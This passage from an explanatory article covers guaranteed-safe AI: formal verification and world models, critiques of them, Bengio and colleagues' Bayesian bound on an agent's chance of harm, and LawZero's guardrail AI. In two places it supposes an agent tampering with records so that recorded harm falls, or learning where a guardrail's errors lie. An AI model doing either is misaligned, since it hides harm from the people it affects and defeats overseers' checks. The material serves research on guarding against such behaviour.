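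- The worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, the world must be predictable enough to model.
- Every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The second reply is the weakest, because a plan can succeed with much less knowledge than a certificate requires. For example, a fraudster who writes to a thousand people needs only one of them to believe the story, but a proof that the message is harmless has to cover all of them. The third reply is correct that other approaches also rely on assumptions, but that doesn't mean anyone can find assumptions that are both true and narrow enough to be useful.

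Critics of the programme object mainly to the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of the programme's biological proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that checks whether the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence stays below a limit. The check requires a model of how molecules cause disease, which depends on much that biologists don't yet know.

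A modeller can't list in advance whose reactions to include in the model, because someone may quote a chatbot's answer in a political speech or forward it to a stranger. Checking whether each statement or image is authentic would not be enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

The two sides disagree less about narrower uses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends starting with devices such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. A proof about such a device can rule out an operation without anyone having to predict what people would have done with the result. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety and thinks that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

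Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would do much of the work of proving theorems, and AI agents now write large software proofs with limited human help. There has been no comparable breakthrough in modelling people since 2024. The learned filters for the robot arm and for text generation described earlier included no worst-case person, so they did not test that part of Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal. Bajcsy and Fisac expected only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warned that these still allow very rare events with severe consequences.

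Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a broader version of this pattern in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Proofs are clearly verifiable, since a small program can check them, but no program can check whether a model of a company's customers has left out an important reaction.

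Kapoor and colleagues consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience can also make filtering an agent's actions easier. If banks could reverse any transfer for 24 hours, a mistaken payment would no longer have to count as a failure, and an agent could make more payments without a perfect model of the recipients.

### Bounding harm without knowing the right model

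Another approach is to keep many models of the world and act on the most worrying one that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of models, each with a prior probability. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the models that predicted them well and lowers the probability of the rest. Each model also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

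Suppose an agent wants to e-mail all of a bank's customers about a change to their accounts, and three theories remain:

| How customers respond | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost everyone ignores the e-mail | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some misunderstand it and miss payments | 9% | 2% |
| Many think the bank is failing and withdraw their money | 1% | 60% |

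The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 0.87%. A filter that used this average with a 5% limit would allow the e-mail. But if the third theory is true, the risk is 60%.

Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest chance of harm among the plausible theories as their bound. They rank the theories from most to least probable and count a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the first two theories qualify and the bound is 2%, so the filter allows the e-mail. With α = 0.005, the third theory also qualifies and the bound rises to 60%, so the filter blocks the e-mail.

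They prove that the true chance of harm stays within this bound at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The theorem does not require observations to be independent, so it can cover an agent whose actions influence what it sees. But the true theory has to be on the list and have a reasonably large prior probability. If its prior is one in a million and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.00000005. The filter then has to account for extremely improbable theories, and one of them may well predict that an ordinary e-mail will cause a disaster. Choosing a larger α makes the filter more useful but loses the guarantee, just as choosing a smaller w did for the car.

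More data helps only where the theories make different predictions about it. Two theories may agree about every e-mail the agent has sent but disagree about a new kind. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting excess of caution as their first open problem. As one remedy, they consider having a mentor show the agent which actions are harmless.

The test used a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine the average rewards, which gives 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The theorem guarantees 95% confidence here only for α below about 0.00005. The filter rejected almost every action when α was close to zero and few when α was close to 1, where it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Intermediate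 values of α performed about as well as the simple average over theories.

The game was a favourable case because the list of theories was short and included the true one. Even so, a filter that knew the true theory often let the agent die when it allowed up to a 10% risk per action, because the risk accumulated over as many as 25 rounds.

For agents that work with institutions, the records may be unreliable. One theory might predict when customers suffer harm, and another when the company records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the company records every case. If the agent then finds a way to stop customers from reporting problems, recorded harm falls, and the second theory fits the data better even though it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues propose choosing α small enough to keep both theories on the plausible list. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as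 harm, the filter can then block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

Bengio is trying to build a system of this general kind. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero is developing an AI meant to be honest and to act as a guardrail for other systems. By July 2026 it had a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use. According to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026), the safety case supports using an AI that is not itself an agent to judge and block the actions of other models.

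Any such guardrail would have to estimate the theories' probabilities with a neural network, because calculating them exactly is impractical for a long list of theories. The 2024 theorem does not cover errors in that estimate. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for these errors and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned where they occur.
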